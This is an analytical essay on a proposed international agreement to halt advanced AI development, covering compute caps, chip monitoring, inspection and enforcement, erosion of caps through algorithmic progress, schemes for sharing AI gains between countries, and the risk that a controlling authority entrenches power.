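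The agreement measures computing capacity in units of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. States would have to move every cluster of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, into declared and monitored facilities within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. States would update their registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. Countries outside the agreement would normally receive no new chips.

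The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach the cap, when the authorities should have found all of them, and what evidence would help foreign inspectors most. The figures come from Scher and colleagues.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Deadline for finding it | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | Satellite images, power use, sales records, whistleblowers |
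| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | Satellite images, power use, sales records, whistleblowers |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Sales records, inspections, whistleblowers |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Sales records, inspections, whistleblowers |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Sales records, whistleblowers |
| 1 | 32 years | None | None |

For most sizes, the deadline falls slightly before a hidden cluster could finish a forbidden run. The largest clusters could finish within hours, but they are the hardest to hide. An H100 uses about 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need 7 megawatts before cooling, and they give off heat that satellites can detect. Sixteen H100s use about as much electricity as 16 American homes. For clusters below about 1,000 chips, inspectors depend mainly on paperwork and people willing to talk. The agreement would protect whistleblowers from retaliation and offer them and their families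 asylum.

Some chips are already unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. A secret project that gathered just 1% of the lower figure in one place would have 1,000 chips and could reach the cap in 12 days. They therefore want to track down existing chips as well as new ones. Although new chips will soon make up most of the world's supply, the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

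A project could also divide its chips among many small sites and connect them over the internet. The original agreement forbade this, but violations would have been hard to detect because each site could be below the reporting limit. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a fix that extends the limit to any cluster whose chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total. In MIRI's simulations, this nearly doubles the cost of such a scheme and multiplies the number of sites by five. The project would then need tens of thousands of sites, and any of the technicians visiting them might report it. It is encouraging that MIRI found the loophole itself and closed it with a small change, but the gap appeared in a carefully written rule after only five months.

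### Seeing what the chips are doing

Once inspectors have located the chips, they still have to find out what the chips are computing. Training a model requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished one (inference), so slow cables between chips hinder training but allow inference. Inspectors could also measure power and heat, ask the operator to declare each computation, and repeat some of the computations to check the declarations.

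Monitoring devices built into the chips would make this less intrusive, but Scher and colleagues expect devices that could withstand a determined state to take another two to five years. Until then, inspectors would have to be on site, and owners would have to switch off any chips that nobody could verify. Sensitive facilities, such as military and intelligence sites, might get more automated monitoring and fewer visits from foreign inspectors. Perhaps no state would sign without this concession, but it weakens inspection where a government could most easily hide a project.

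Inspectors would have the most trouble checking things that leave no physical trace. They might confirm that a data centre is running an old model but not know whether the model is answering customers or doing forbidden research. They also could not detect a new idea that someone has only thought of. The agreement would rely on interviews with researchers, records of where they work, and auditors inside selected organisations to check compliance with the research ban.

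Enforcing a ban on AI research is partly feasible because top AI companies have only roughly 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced models. But about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and Scher and colleagues concede that an alternative approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect, whereas a ban on AI research would cover some work that inspectors could not detect.

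### Responding to violations

Each state would police its own companies and researchers, with penalties severe enough to deter them. A state that suspected another could demand an explanation within five days. If it was not satisfied, the Council could order extra monitoring, make the offender give up hardware or call for sanctions. The Council could also order up to 20 inspections of suspected sites a year in any one country, and the host would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in.

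These powers are strongest against countries that are not on the Council. Because the Council must be unanimous, the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites or a ruling against itself. The agreement compensates by letting each side rely on its own intelligence gathering. A refusal would arouse suspicion but would not reveal what was in the building. Under the version with 15 Council members, a majority could order the inspection, but a great power could still refuse to let inspectors in.

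As a last resort, any member could take "protective actions", which include cyber-attacks, seizing chips and air strikes on facilities. It would need credible evidence that somebody was trying to build superintelligence, and would have to explain its reasons publicly, limit harm to civilians and stop once the threat was gone. The other members would promise not to retaliate. The member could act without the Council's permission. The Council would review the action, but the United States and China could each veto any criticism of their own actions. The agreement spells this out because the threat is meant to deter violations. Whether it would deter a major power is covered in the discussion of how states join and leave.

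Scher and colleagues cite the 2025 air strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities as a precedent, but Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since. An attack can destroy known facilities but leave inspectors knowing less about the rest.

### How fast a cap wears out

A speed limit of 50 kilometres per hour allows the same speed every year. A compute cap of 10²⁴ FLOP allows more every year, because developers learn to train better models with the same computation. If training efficiency doubles every eight months, then after *t* months the same computation buys

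2^(*t*/8)

times as much effective training. Three years contain 4.5 doublings, and 2^4.5 is about 23. A developer just inside the cap would then achieve what had taken 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start. To keep the limit equally strict, the authority would have to lower it to about 4.4 × 10²² FLOP.

The limit on unmonitored chips becomes less effective in the same way. At the start, 16 H100s need two years to reach the cap. Three years later, they could produce an equally capable model in 32 days. To keep hidden training as slow as before, the authority would have to lower the limit from 16 H100s to 0.7. MIRI's *Summary* puts the capacity of one H100 at three to ten times that of most home computers, so the authority would be monitoring anyone with more than two to seven home computers.

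Several estimates are close to the eight-month figure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three, in which the required computation halves every eight, six and seven and a half months. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled four estimates and estimated that efficiency doubles about every nine months. Half the weight in that estimate is on the cost of running models, so it is only a rough guide to training.

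Other estimates are much higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, counting better data and the training that follows a model's initial training, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found yearly gains of 16-fold to 60-fold between 2023 and 2025. Its forecast for the following year was about 20-fold, with an 80% range from twofold to 200-fold.

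| Estimate | Gain per year | Gain after three years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | 2.5 times | 16 times |
| Doubling every eight months | 2.8 times | 23 times |
| Epoch AI | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| MIRI | 20 times | 8,000 times |

The estimates differ partly because the data are poor. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and few tests of ability remain useful for long. The estimates also measure different things. MIRI looked at how quickly the computation needed to match an existing model's abilities falls. One way to reduce it is distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the computation. Distillation helps developers catch up with the frontier, but it may not help them get beyond it. A cap meant to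 prevent superintelligence could therefore last longer than the highest estimates suggest, while a cap meant to keep most people from obtaining today's best abilities would not.

The cap might even slow the algorithmic progress that erodes it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most past gains to a few changes that help large training runs much more than small ones. A standard estimate of the gain over a decade is 22,000-fold, but for tiny runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP it may have been only 20-fold, less than the gain from better hardware. If that pattern holds, keeping training runs small also keeps the gains small. But the experiments behind this finding used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, a millionth of the cap, so relying on it would be risky.

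### How the agreement tries to slow the erosion

MIRI set the cap well below the frontier partly because it expected one or two years to pass before the agreement took effect. One year has now passed, and a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP adopted today would be 2.5 to 10 times looser than when MIRI proposed it, based on Tadepalli's figure and Epoch AI's best guess.

After adoption, the main protection would be the ban on research. If the ban halved the speed of progress, so that efficiency doubled every 16 months, efficiency would grow about 5-fold in three years instead of 23-fold. Making the initial cap ten times stricter would offset only about 27 months of progress at the original speed. In the long run, the agreement therefore depends more on the research ban than on the exact level of the cap, although the ban is the hardest part for inspectors to check.

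The list of approved methods would keep new techniques out of the runs that inspectors supervise. The technical body would also test models from the middle band to see whether a given amount of computation was producing more capable models than before, and could then propose a lower cap. In an emergency, its Director-General could lower the cap immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

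The vetoes can therefore weaken the limits, although Scher and colleagues value the need for consensus because it makes the limits hard to relax under pressure. A cap that loses strength by itself will loosen whenever the Council cannot agree to lower it. Negotiators could avoid this by making the cap fall on a fixed schedule unless both countries agreed to stop it, so that deadlock would tighten the limits. They would still have to guess the schedule, and with estimates ranging from twofold to 200-fold a year, they could easily make it far too slow or needlessly severe.

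### If progress needs less training

The agreement assumes that better AI requires large training runs. This is becoming less true, because some recent models perform better by using more computation to reason before they answer. A cap on training does not cover that computation. Monitoring chips would still be useful, since anyone running many copies of a powerful model needs large clusters, which inspectors could restrict or shut down. But inspectors would have to judge what the models were being used for, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder than detecting training. It might become impossible as models improve.

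The drafters hoped that acting early would let them avoid intrusive controls on the use of existing models. In August 2025 it was not obvious to them that those models could help much in creating superintelligence. By October 2026, as Tadepalli notes, AI companies were reporting that AI had accelerated their own research. An agreement adopted now would therefore probably need such controls.

Tadepalli's model shows how AI might keep improving even if the number of chips stayed the same. AI takes over more research tasks, and greater efficiency lets the same chips do more of the work. Progress accelerates by itself only if both trends are fast enough. This happened in 49% of the simulations overall, but in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency gains and 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability, and the model leaves out the computing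 power needed for experiments, which could also slow progress.

If the model is roughly right, freezing the supply of chips would not be enough, and slowing gains in efficiency would matter a great deal. The research ban targets those gains. But its checks, such as interviews and employment records, were designed for human researchers and would reveal little about research done by AI, so inspectors would have to look for that research in the data centres.

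A new approach to AI that needed few chips would be worse, because it would make the cap and the chip register almost useless and leave the authority with only the research ban, intelligence and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues say the agreement "would not be robust" to such a development. They reply that the technical body could extend the ban to other promising approaches, and that governments should act before one succeeds. That is a good argument for acting soon, but the design would still depend just as much on the current way of building AI.

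### If powerful models are free to download

The best open-weight models are now some months behind the best closed ones. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The agreement would let people keep using such models but limit further training of them to 10²³ FLOP. Sixteen H100s, the most anyone could own without monitoring, would reach that limit in 73 days but would take two years to reach the general cap, so the limit on further training is easier to break unnoticed.

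The delay of some months is also roughly how long governments have to act. If a closed model turns out to be too dangerous for general use, an open-weight model with similar abilities may soon follow, and an agreement adopted after that would have to control what people do with their own computers. Scher and colleagues give this as a reason not to wait for clearer evidence of danger. They argue that limits on training no longer suffice once a system can cause a catastrophe just by running.

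Even then, monitoring large clusters would help against a large swarm of AI agents, because someone with a few chips could run a few copies of a model but not many thousands. It would not help against a single person who wanted advice on making a biological weapon. Protecting against that requires defences such as vaccines, which Scher and colleagues support but do not expect to be enough, because some attacks may remain much cheaper than the protection against them.

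### If there is a second source of chips

Control over chips is strongest while nearly all of them come from a few companies. China is building its own supply chain but is still far behind. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee (*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Epoch AI, 2026).

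A gap of that size matters in a race to the frontier, but it hardly matters under such a low cap. Even if the world's largest data centre had only 100,000 H100s, 7% of its capacity could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in less than two days. A country far behind in chips can therefore still have many times the computing power it needs to break the agreement.

If China took part, most of the system could still work. Inspectors would need access to chip factories in China as well as Taiwan, and would have to treat the sales records with more caution, because they would come from companies in the country under inspection. Satellites would still find the large data centres, and those using Huawei's chips would be easier to spot because the chips use more energy for the same computation.

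If China stayed out of the coalition, export controls would be much less effective, because China could equip itself and supply others. The coalition could still monitor China, impose sanctions and threaten protective actions, but against a nuclear power these measures are weak or very dangerous. Scher and colleagues do not claim their design would work here. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the most advanced Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

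If monitoring chip production becomes infeasible, their fallback is to ban the production of new AI chips altogether. Inspectors would then only have to confirm that factories had closed or were making other kinds of chips, rather than follow every AI chip to its destination. The world would lose the benefits of new AI chips in medicine and industry, and inspectors would still need access to every factory that could make them.

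## Sharing the gains between countries

Limits on AI hold only if the countries able to break them take part. Sanctions and air strikes can pressure a country to join, and a share of the gains can give it an incentive to join. Redistribution is also meant to be fair to people and countries that would lose income or influence as AI advances. Proposals often combine these two purposes, but a scheme can achieve one without achieving the other.

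### Fairness and payment for compliance

*The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) argues that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who did nothing to develop it. It contrasts two inventions. A family of London barber-surgeons invented obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations, while mothers and babies died in births that forceps could have made safer. Volvo let other carmakers use its 1959 seat belt without paying royalties, and the belt has saved an estimated 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone.

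They give five arguments, based on human rights, the good that technology could do, the luck of where people are born, the worldwide stock of knowledge that inventors draw on, and injustice in the global economy. They do not think any single argument settles the matter. The human rights argument, for example, strongly supports helping people in extreme poverty but does not support further help once their basic needs are met. The claim also covers only material benefit, so a scheme could satisfy it and still leave the recipients without influence. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) treats influence as a separate goal called technological self-determination, meaning that a country can shape AI for itself instead of relying on foreign systems.

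When benefits are used to secure compliance, a country's need matters less than what it could do outside the agreement. Scholefield and colleagues describe proposals that would offer AI resources and technology to states behind the frontier to persuade them to join, and restrict trade in AI products with states that lack certification. A rich country with its own chip factories could break a compute cap, while a poor country without data centres could not, even though the poor country may have the stronger claim in fairness.

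### What compliance costs

A state has reason to join if it expects to be at least as well off inside the agreement as outside. Let V_in be the value of joining before any payment, V_out the value of staying outside before any penalty, S the cost of sanctions on outsiders, and T the transfer to members. The state joins if V_in + T is at least V_out − S, so the transfer must satisfy

T ≥ V_out − S − V_in.

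Suppose a country values joining at 100 and staying outside at 130, and sanctions would reduce the value of staying outside by 10. It needs a transfer of at least 20 to join. If more powerful AI raises the value of staying outside to 200, it needs at least 90. The required transfer thus rises with the power of the technology. In this example, it becomes four and a half times as large when the value of staying outside, before sanctions, rises by about half.

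Tougher sanctions could keep the necessary transfer at 20, but they would have to impose a loss of 80 on the country instead of 10. Making membership more valuable also helps. If better AI benefited members in the same proportion as outsiders, V_in would rise to about 154 and the necessary transfer would be about 36.

The payment a country requires depends partly on what it believes. If it sees only an even chance that the money will arrive, it will want a promise of 40 instead of 20, or 180 instead of 90. Convincing evidence of danger can reduce the payment needed. Suppose the country thinks that staying outside carries a 20% risk of a disaster that would cost it everything, and that joining would remove the risk. An outside option of 200 is then worth only 160, and the country will accept 50 instead of 90.

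Paying each country only what it requires to join also rewards threats, because a country can demand more by starting an AI programme or pretending to have one. Equal payments avoid this but cost more. If three countries require payments of 0, 20 and 90 to join, separate deals cost 110 in total, while equal payments large enough to bring in all three cost 270. Separate deals also give nothing to a country that would join without payment, however poor it is.

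### Pledges by AI companies

The main proposals differ in who pays and in who could make them pay.

| Scheme | Who pays | On what base | Who receives | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | AI companies that sign | Profits above 0.1% of world output | People worldwide, through a body that distributes the money | Courts, under a contract |
| Coordinated capital tax | Owners of capital | Wealth or the income from it | Whomever the taxing governments choose | National tax offices, with sanctions against tax havens |
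| Public wealth fund | Shareholders of AI companies | Part of each company's stock | Citizens of one country or of all member countries | The companies' home governments |
| Shared access | Member states, donors and AI companies | Money, chips or use of models | Governments, researchers and businesses in countries with little AI | Whoever provides the access and can withdraw it |

O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed that AI companies promise to give away part of any extraordinary profits, and make this promise before they have a serious prospect of earning them. A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that.

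In their example, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes about $24 billion from the 1% band and $464 billion from the 20% band. The total of $488 billion is just under a tenth of its profit.

Such a promise costs a company little while success is unlikely. For a company with a 1% chance of success, O'Keefe and colleagues estimate an expected cost of about $650 million in present value, only about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. At a 50% chance, the same calculation gives more than $32 billion. Companies would probably refuse to sign once the windfall was widely expected.

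An early promise to share gains may also not last. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns and promised any excess to a non-profit. Dennis and colleagues cite reports that it later planned to drop this model to become more attractive to investors.

O'Keefe and colleagues concede that taxing the windfall might be better overall, but their clause needs the consent of individual companies rather than political majorities, and it can send money abroad. However, companies that never sign would owe nothing, and those that sign might shift profits to avoid paying. Companies could also owe less by splitting up, because the bands apply to each company's profits separately. One company earning 2% of world output would owe about 0.2% of world output, whereas twenty companies earning 0.1% each would owe nothing on the same total. The clause could do a lot for fairness if a few companies became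 enormously profitable, but it gives governments hardly any reason to obey a treaty, because citizens would benefit whether or not their government obeyed.

### Taxes on capital

Taxes can reach companies and owners who would never share their gains voluntarily. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue for a global tax that takes a larger share of larger fortunes. They start from Thomas Piketty's argument that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, when capital and labour needed each other. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so as capital accumulated, its returns fell and wages rose. This correction stops once robots can do all the work, because extra capital no longer needs extra workers.

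Nearly all income would then go to the owners of capital. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and approaches 1 if one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for American wealth and probably well over 0.9 for ownership of listed shares. The highest income Gini recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

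The gap between countries would also stop closing. Poor countries have grown faster than rich ones, on average, for 75 years, because imported machines and know-how made their underused workers more productive. If machines can run without workers, a country that starts with a tenth as much capital per person as a rich one will keep earning roughly a tenth as much income per person. Owning raw materials would not help much, since natural resources earn only about 5% of world income.

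Existing taxes are a poor basis for redistribution. UTS's *Do tech billionaires dream of shared abundance* (2026) reports economist Gabriel Zucman's finding that in France, working-class people pay about 45% of their income in tax, the middle classes about 50%, and the ultra-rich only 13%. The ultra-rich's wealth grows without showing up as taxable income, which is a reason to tax the wealth itself.

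A country that does this alone may drive investment away, because owners can build their next factory elsewhere. Trammell and Patel expect automation to speed this up. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, one raises its tax, and the investor puts all new returns into the other. The low-tax country would have twice as much of the investor's capital after about a decade at a 5% return, or after a year at 100%. Robot factories would also not need a skilled local workforce, and some might operate at sea or in space, outside any country's jurisdiction.

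Countries could try to agree on a common tax rate and punish those that undercut it. Today's tax havens are small enough that other countries can punish them with little harm to themselves. But in an automated economy, the country that attracted the most capital might outgrow the rest of the world combined. In the compliance condition, V_out would rise and S would fall towards zero. Trammell and Patel hope that AI will make it easier to monitor agreements and commit to punishments, but they call this hope "tenuous".

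The economist Brian Albrecht disputes both the forecast and the remedy. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), he argues that capital's share of income could rise to 70% or 80% and stop there, because fast progress makes machines obsolete quickly. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year and savers want a 3% return, new machines must yield 33% a year, however many there already are, or the stock of machines will stop growing.

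He also argues that workers would pay much of the tax. If savers insist on a 4% return after tax, a 20% tax on capital income means an investment must earn 5% before tax, so nobody builds the machines that would have earned between 4% and 5%. Workers with fewer machines produce less and earn lower wages. A worldwide tax rate prevents investors from avoiding the tax by moving capital abroad, but people can still save less.

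Albrecht's objection is strongest during the transition, while most people still live on wages. If wages had almost vanished, there would be little wage income left to lose, although lower saving would still slow growth. Trammell and Patel accept that the tax is inefficient and would become more so, but think it worthwhile for anyone who wants to limit inequality. Albrecht mentions taxes on consumption or land as alternatives. Trammell and Patel reply that a flat consumption tax would still let ownership concentrate, and that a tax on natural resources cannot raise more than the resources earn.

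Even a successful global tax would not necessarily share anything between countries. A common rate stops governments from competing for capital, but each could keep the revenue it collects, and nearly all of that revenue would come from the countries where the capital is. The record of foreign aid is discouraging. Dennis and colleagues note that in 2023 only five of 31 mostly rich OECD countries exceeded the UN's target of giving 0.7% of national income. Trammell and Patel themselves call redistribution between countries even more utopian than a tax that works within them.

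### Public wealth funds

A government can also take a stake in AI companies instead of taxing their owners. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in June 2026 that would put half the stock of every American AI company with annual sales above $200 million into a public fund. The fund would be worth about $7 trillion at current valuations and pay out 5% a year, or about $1,000 per American, according to Fortune (2026).

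The AI companies like the general idea. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders quotes OpenAI's call for a "public wealth fund" and Anthropic's for "national sovereign wealth funds with stakes in A.I." But the companies may want smaller stakes than he does. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested that every leading American developer give 5% of its shares to a fund like Alaska's, which pays residents a dividend from oil wealth. OpenAI's contribution would be worth about $42.6 billion, and paying out 5% of that each year would give each American roughly $6. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that the companies want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit.

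These are national plans. If the annual payout from Sanders's fund were divided equally among everyone on Earth, each person would get a little over $40. If it were divided equally among the UN's 193 member states, each state would get $1.8 billion, which is about $180,000 per person in a country of 10,000 people and $1.30 per person in a country of 1.4 billion. Dennis and colleagues list the choice between equal shares for states and shares by population as an unsettled question.

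They also describe an international version, in which a group of governments buys shares along the AI supply chain and distributes the dividends abroad. One attraction is that the fund would grow with AI companies, so it would have the most money when AI was disrupting livelihoods the most. It could also serve both purposes if part of the dividends went to poor people and part to governments that kept the agreement.

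The owner of such a fund profits from the industry it may have to restrain. If the global authority owned half of every AI company, a halt like the one MIRI proposes would reduce the value of its assets and shrink the payments meant to persuade countries to accept the halt. To keep the option of a halt, the authority would need a fund with plenty of other investments, but that fund would track AI's gains less closely.

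Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) praises the bill's two aims, democratic control and shared rewards, but reaches a very different conclusion about how to achieve them. Rewards can be shared without democratic control. A country could receive AI dividends without any say in what the companies build, just as Alaska's residents receive oil dividends without running the oil companies.

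### Access to models and computing power

Countries can share the technology itself as well as the money it earns. Ho and colleagues propose a Frontier AI Collaborative, an international partnership of governments and companies that would buy or develop advanced AI and make it available where the market does not. Member states and development programmes would pool their money. The Collaborative could negotiate with AI companies much as Gavi, the vaccine alliance, negotiates bulk contracts with drug makers. It could also adapt systems to languages and needs that commercial developers neglect.

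Price is one barrier to access. Dennis and colleagues calculated that moderate monthly use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, cost about $18 through the developer's programming interface. That was a small fraction of average income in the United States, but 9% of monthly output per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. Prices per unit of text have been falling fast, and free downloadable models are nearly as capable as the leading ones, so a scheme that mainly subsidised access might soon be unnecessary.

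Other barriers will remain even if AI becomes cheaper. About a third of the world's population has no reliable internet access, and many people lack steady electricity or the skills to use AI well. Ho and colleagues doubt that a Collaborative would be an effective way to promote development unless it also paid for education and infrastructure. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with digital infrastructure and specialised tools for health care, farming and public services, which carry little risk of misuse.

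Computing power would give recipients more independence. Participants at a summit in Barbados in November 2026 proposed shared regional pools of chips, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Under a treaty like MIRI's, these chips would have to be in monitored facilities, so recipients could run models for their own purposes but could not train any model they liked.

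Access to advanced AI has an advantage over cash as a reward for compliance, because the provider can withdraw it from a country that breaks the rules. Ho and colleagues suggest offering it to states that accept stricter regulation or limits on military AI. Access to a model on the provider's servers makes membership more valuable and ends if the country leaves. Downloaded weights or unmonitored chips stay with the country, so they also raise the value of being outside the agreement (V_out), and the country may need larger rewards to stay. They may also help others build weapons or join the race. The safest form of access is therefore the one that leaves the recipient most dependent on the provider, which undermines the goal of self-determination.

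### When the gains are smaller, more concentrated or harder to reach

If the gains from AI were small or slow, no company would reach the Windfall Clause's threshold, so the clause would have nothing to distribute. A wealth fund would own shares in disappointing companies, and if they made no profit, it could pay its 5% only by selling shares. But countries would also gain less by staying outside. If staying outside were worth 105 instead of 130, sanctions of 10 would be enough to secure compliance without any transfer. Inexpensive help with internet access and public services would be worthwhile even without an AI boom.

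If the gains from AI were concentrated in one or two countries, every scheme for sharing them would depend on those countries. The United States and China already restrict what they share. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) argue in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* that the rivalry between the two countries significantly influences who benefits from AI. Dennis and colleagues expect sharing to be most contentious when AI is most strategically important, which is also when other countries would most want a share.

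Compliance is a further problem because the leading country has the most to gain by staying outside the agreement. If it needs a transfer of 90 to join, poorer countries cannot afford it, and the leader would gain nothing by paying itself. Payments alone can bring in followers, which matter least to the race, but the leader needs another reason to join, such as fear of an accident or of what its rival might do.

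Of these schemes, taxes on investment within a country's borders are the most vulnerable to capital moving abroad. A wealth fund that owns part of a company keeps its share when the company builds data centres abroad, and a windfall pledge still applies. Neither covers a new company that starts in a country outside the scheme. Early ownership would therefore help for a while, but it would not be a permanent substitute for coordination.

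Sharing the gains would be hardest if the paying countries no longer needed the recipients. Rich countries now need other people's labour and markets, which gives those people some bargaining power. With full automation, rich countries might need neither. A country with no AI industry and nothing to sell would have a low V_out, so a scheme that paid only for compliance would pay it little or nothing, just when its need was greatest. Promises of future payments would also be less credible, because the payer would lose little by breaking them.

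Trammell and Patel reply that power may come from being "sufficient for destruction" as well as from being necessary for production, and that AI may spread destructive power widely. But paying poor countries because they could release a virus would be a grim kind of fairness, and the authority's limits on AI are meant to keep that power from spreading. It would be better to transfer assets while the recipients still have something to bargain with. A country that already owns shares depends less on goodwill than one promised annual aid, though it still depends on courts to recognise its ownership.

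### Power over incomes

Whoever controls the payments can use them against critics. Dennis and colleagues describe two ways this could happen between states. A leading country could restrict technology that would otherwise spread through trade, then offer to relax the restrictions in return for concessions. It could also supply AI on generous terms until another country's economy and public services relied on it, then threaten to cut off the supply.

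Individuals could be even more exposed. If wages disappeared and most people lived on payments from the authority, it could punish a journalist or an opposition leader without imprisoning them, by stopping their payments openly or under the pretext of an administrative error. Even a national fund raises this concern in a milder form. Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and approved by the Senate, would run Sanders's fund, and the Washington Examiner's *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy* warns of their influence over the AI sector and beyond.

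One reply is to leave officials as little discretion as possible. A fixed formula could give every person the same amount regardless of need or conduct, and a separate court could hear complaints. Different bodies would handle payments and AI licensing, and several independent funds could share the payments so that none controlled anyone's whole income. These rules protect people only while somebody can enforce them, which raises the question of who controls the authority.

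Another reply is to give people capital instead of an allowance. Trammell and Patel favour this because otherwise the state might as well own everything and share out the proceeds. Critics could live on their own capital, but people who sold or spent theirs might never recover in an economy without wages. Trammell and Patel therefore consider a legal limit on how fast people may spend, which somebody would have to administer.

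The two purposes of redistribution conflict, because a payment for compliance must stop when a country cheats, while a payment that protects critics must continue whatever they or their government do. An authority could pay people unconditionally and governments conditionally, so that citizens would not lose their income when their government cheated. But this would be expensive, because the unconditional payments would not reduce the conditional ones. People would receive the unconditional payments whether or not their country joined, so these would raise V_in and V_out by the same amount and cancel out of the compliance condition. The government that needed a transfer of 90 would still need all 90 in addition to what its citizens received.

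## Who controls the authority, and the danger of permanent misrule

An authority able to stop every dangerous AI project would know where the world's AI chips are, have the right to enter any data centre, and be able to punish anyone who resisted. Whoever controlled it could use the same powers to stay in control. They could switch off the computers of a government that wanted to replace them, or declare a rival laboratory illegal and close it. Careful drafting can reduce this danger but cannot remove it, because an authority strong enough to stop a determined state would also be strong enough to defy it. 80,000 Hours warns in *Risks of stable totalitarianism* that bodies that monitor and enforce rules against global dangers concentrate power that totalitarians could capture, though it does not consider this particularly likely.

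### Kant and Deudney on world government

Immanuel Kant wrote in the *First Supplement* to *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that independent states live in a condition of war unless a federation keeps them from fighting. He preferred even this condition of war to merging the states under one power. He argued that laws lose force as a government's territory grows, so a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and then fall into anarchy. He hoped for a peace based on a balance between states in lively competition.

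Kant's prediction is partly reassuring, because the despotism eventually collapses. He expected the collapse because distant officials govern badly, a reasonable assumption when orders travelled on horseback. But a world government with competent AI administrators in every district might not have that weakness, so its despotism could last.

Kant also thought that a good constitution does not need good people. He argued that the problem of organising a state can be solved "even for a race of devils, if only they are intelligent", by arranging their selfish aims so that they check each other. This works only if each devil has enough power to hinder the rest.

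The political scientist Daniel Deudney applies similar ideas to nuclear weapons. In *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security* (2024), he explains that some people who want radical nuclear control call for a world state, while others fear that it would become a totalitarian despotism. His own proposal, summarised in the interview *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future* (2016), is a world government without a world state. States would bind each other with increasingly authoritative restraints, with nobody above them all. For example, a global agency that held part of the launch codes for nuclear weapons could prevent a launch but not order one. Similarly, the MIRI agreement requires both American and Chinese inspectors to approve a training run.

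Deudney calls such an order "negarchy", a third option besides anarchy and hierarchy. His example in *The Philadelphian system* is the American Union from 1787 to 1861, which ended in civil war. Mutual restraint can therefore work for a long time, but it can also fail violently. Takashi Inoguchi's 2008 review of Deudney's book *Bounding Power* also objects that Deudney does not make clear how the world could reach such an order without much violence or a rigid hierarchy.

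In the 2016 interview, Deudney doubted that anyone could create a world state by conquest. Nuclear weapons have made countries easier to destroy but harder to conquer, and he did not expect any country to regain the superiority on Earth that conquest would require. Advanced AI might give a country that superiority.

### What used to end tyrannies

The economist Bryan Caplan asked whether totalitarian regimes were bound to be short-lived or whether the world was lucky, in his chapter "The Totalitarian Threat", which he excerpted on the blog Econlib in 2005. Hitler's empire was supposed to last a thousand years but fell in war after less than 13. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China began to relax after Mao's death.

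Caplan argues that a regime lasts only if its next leaders still believe in it. While freer countries exist, the regime must let potential successors learn from them or fall dangerously behind, but what the successors see abroad weakens their faith in the system. The developments he feared most were therefore technology that solves this succession problem and movement towards world government, which would remove the outside examples.

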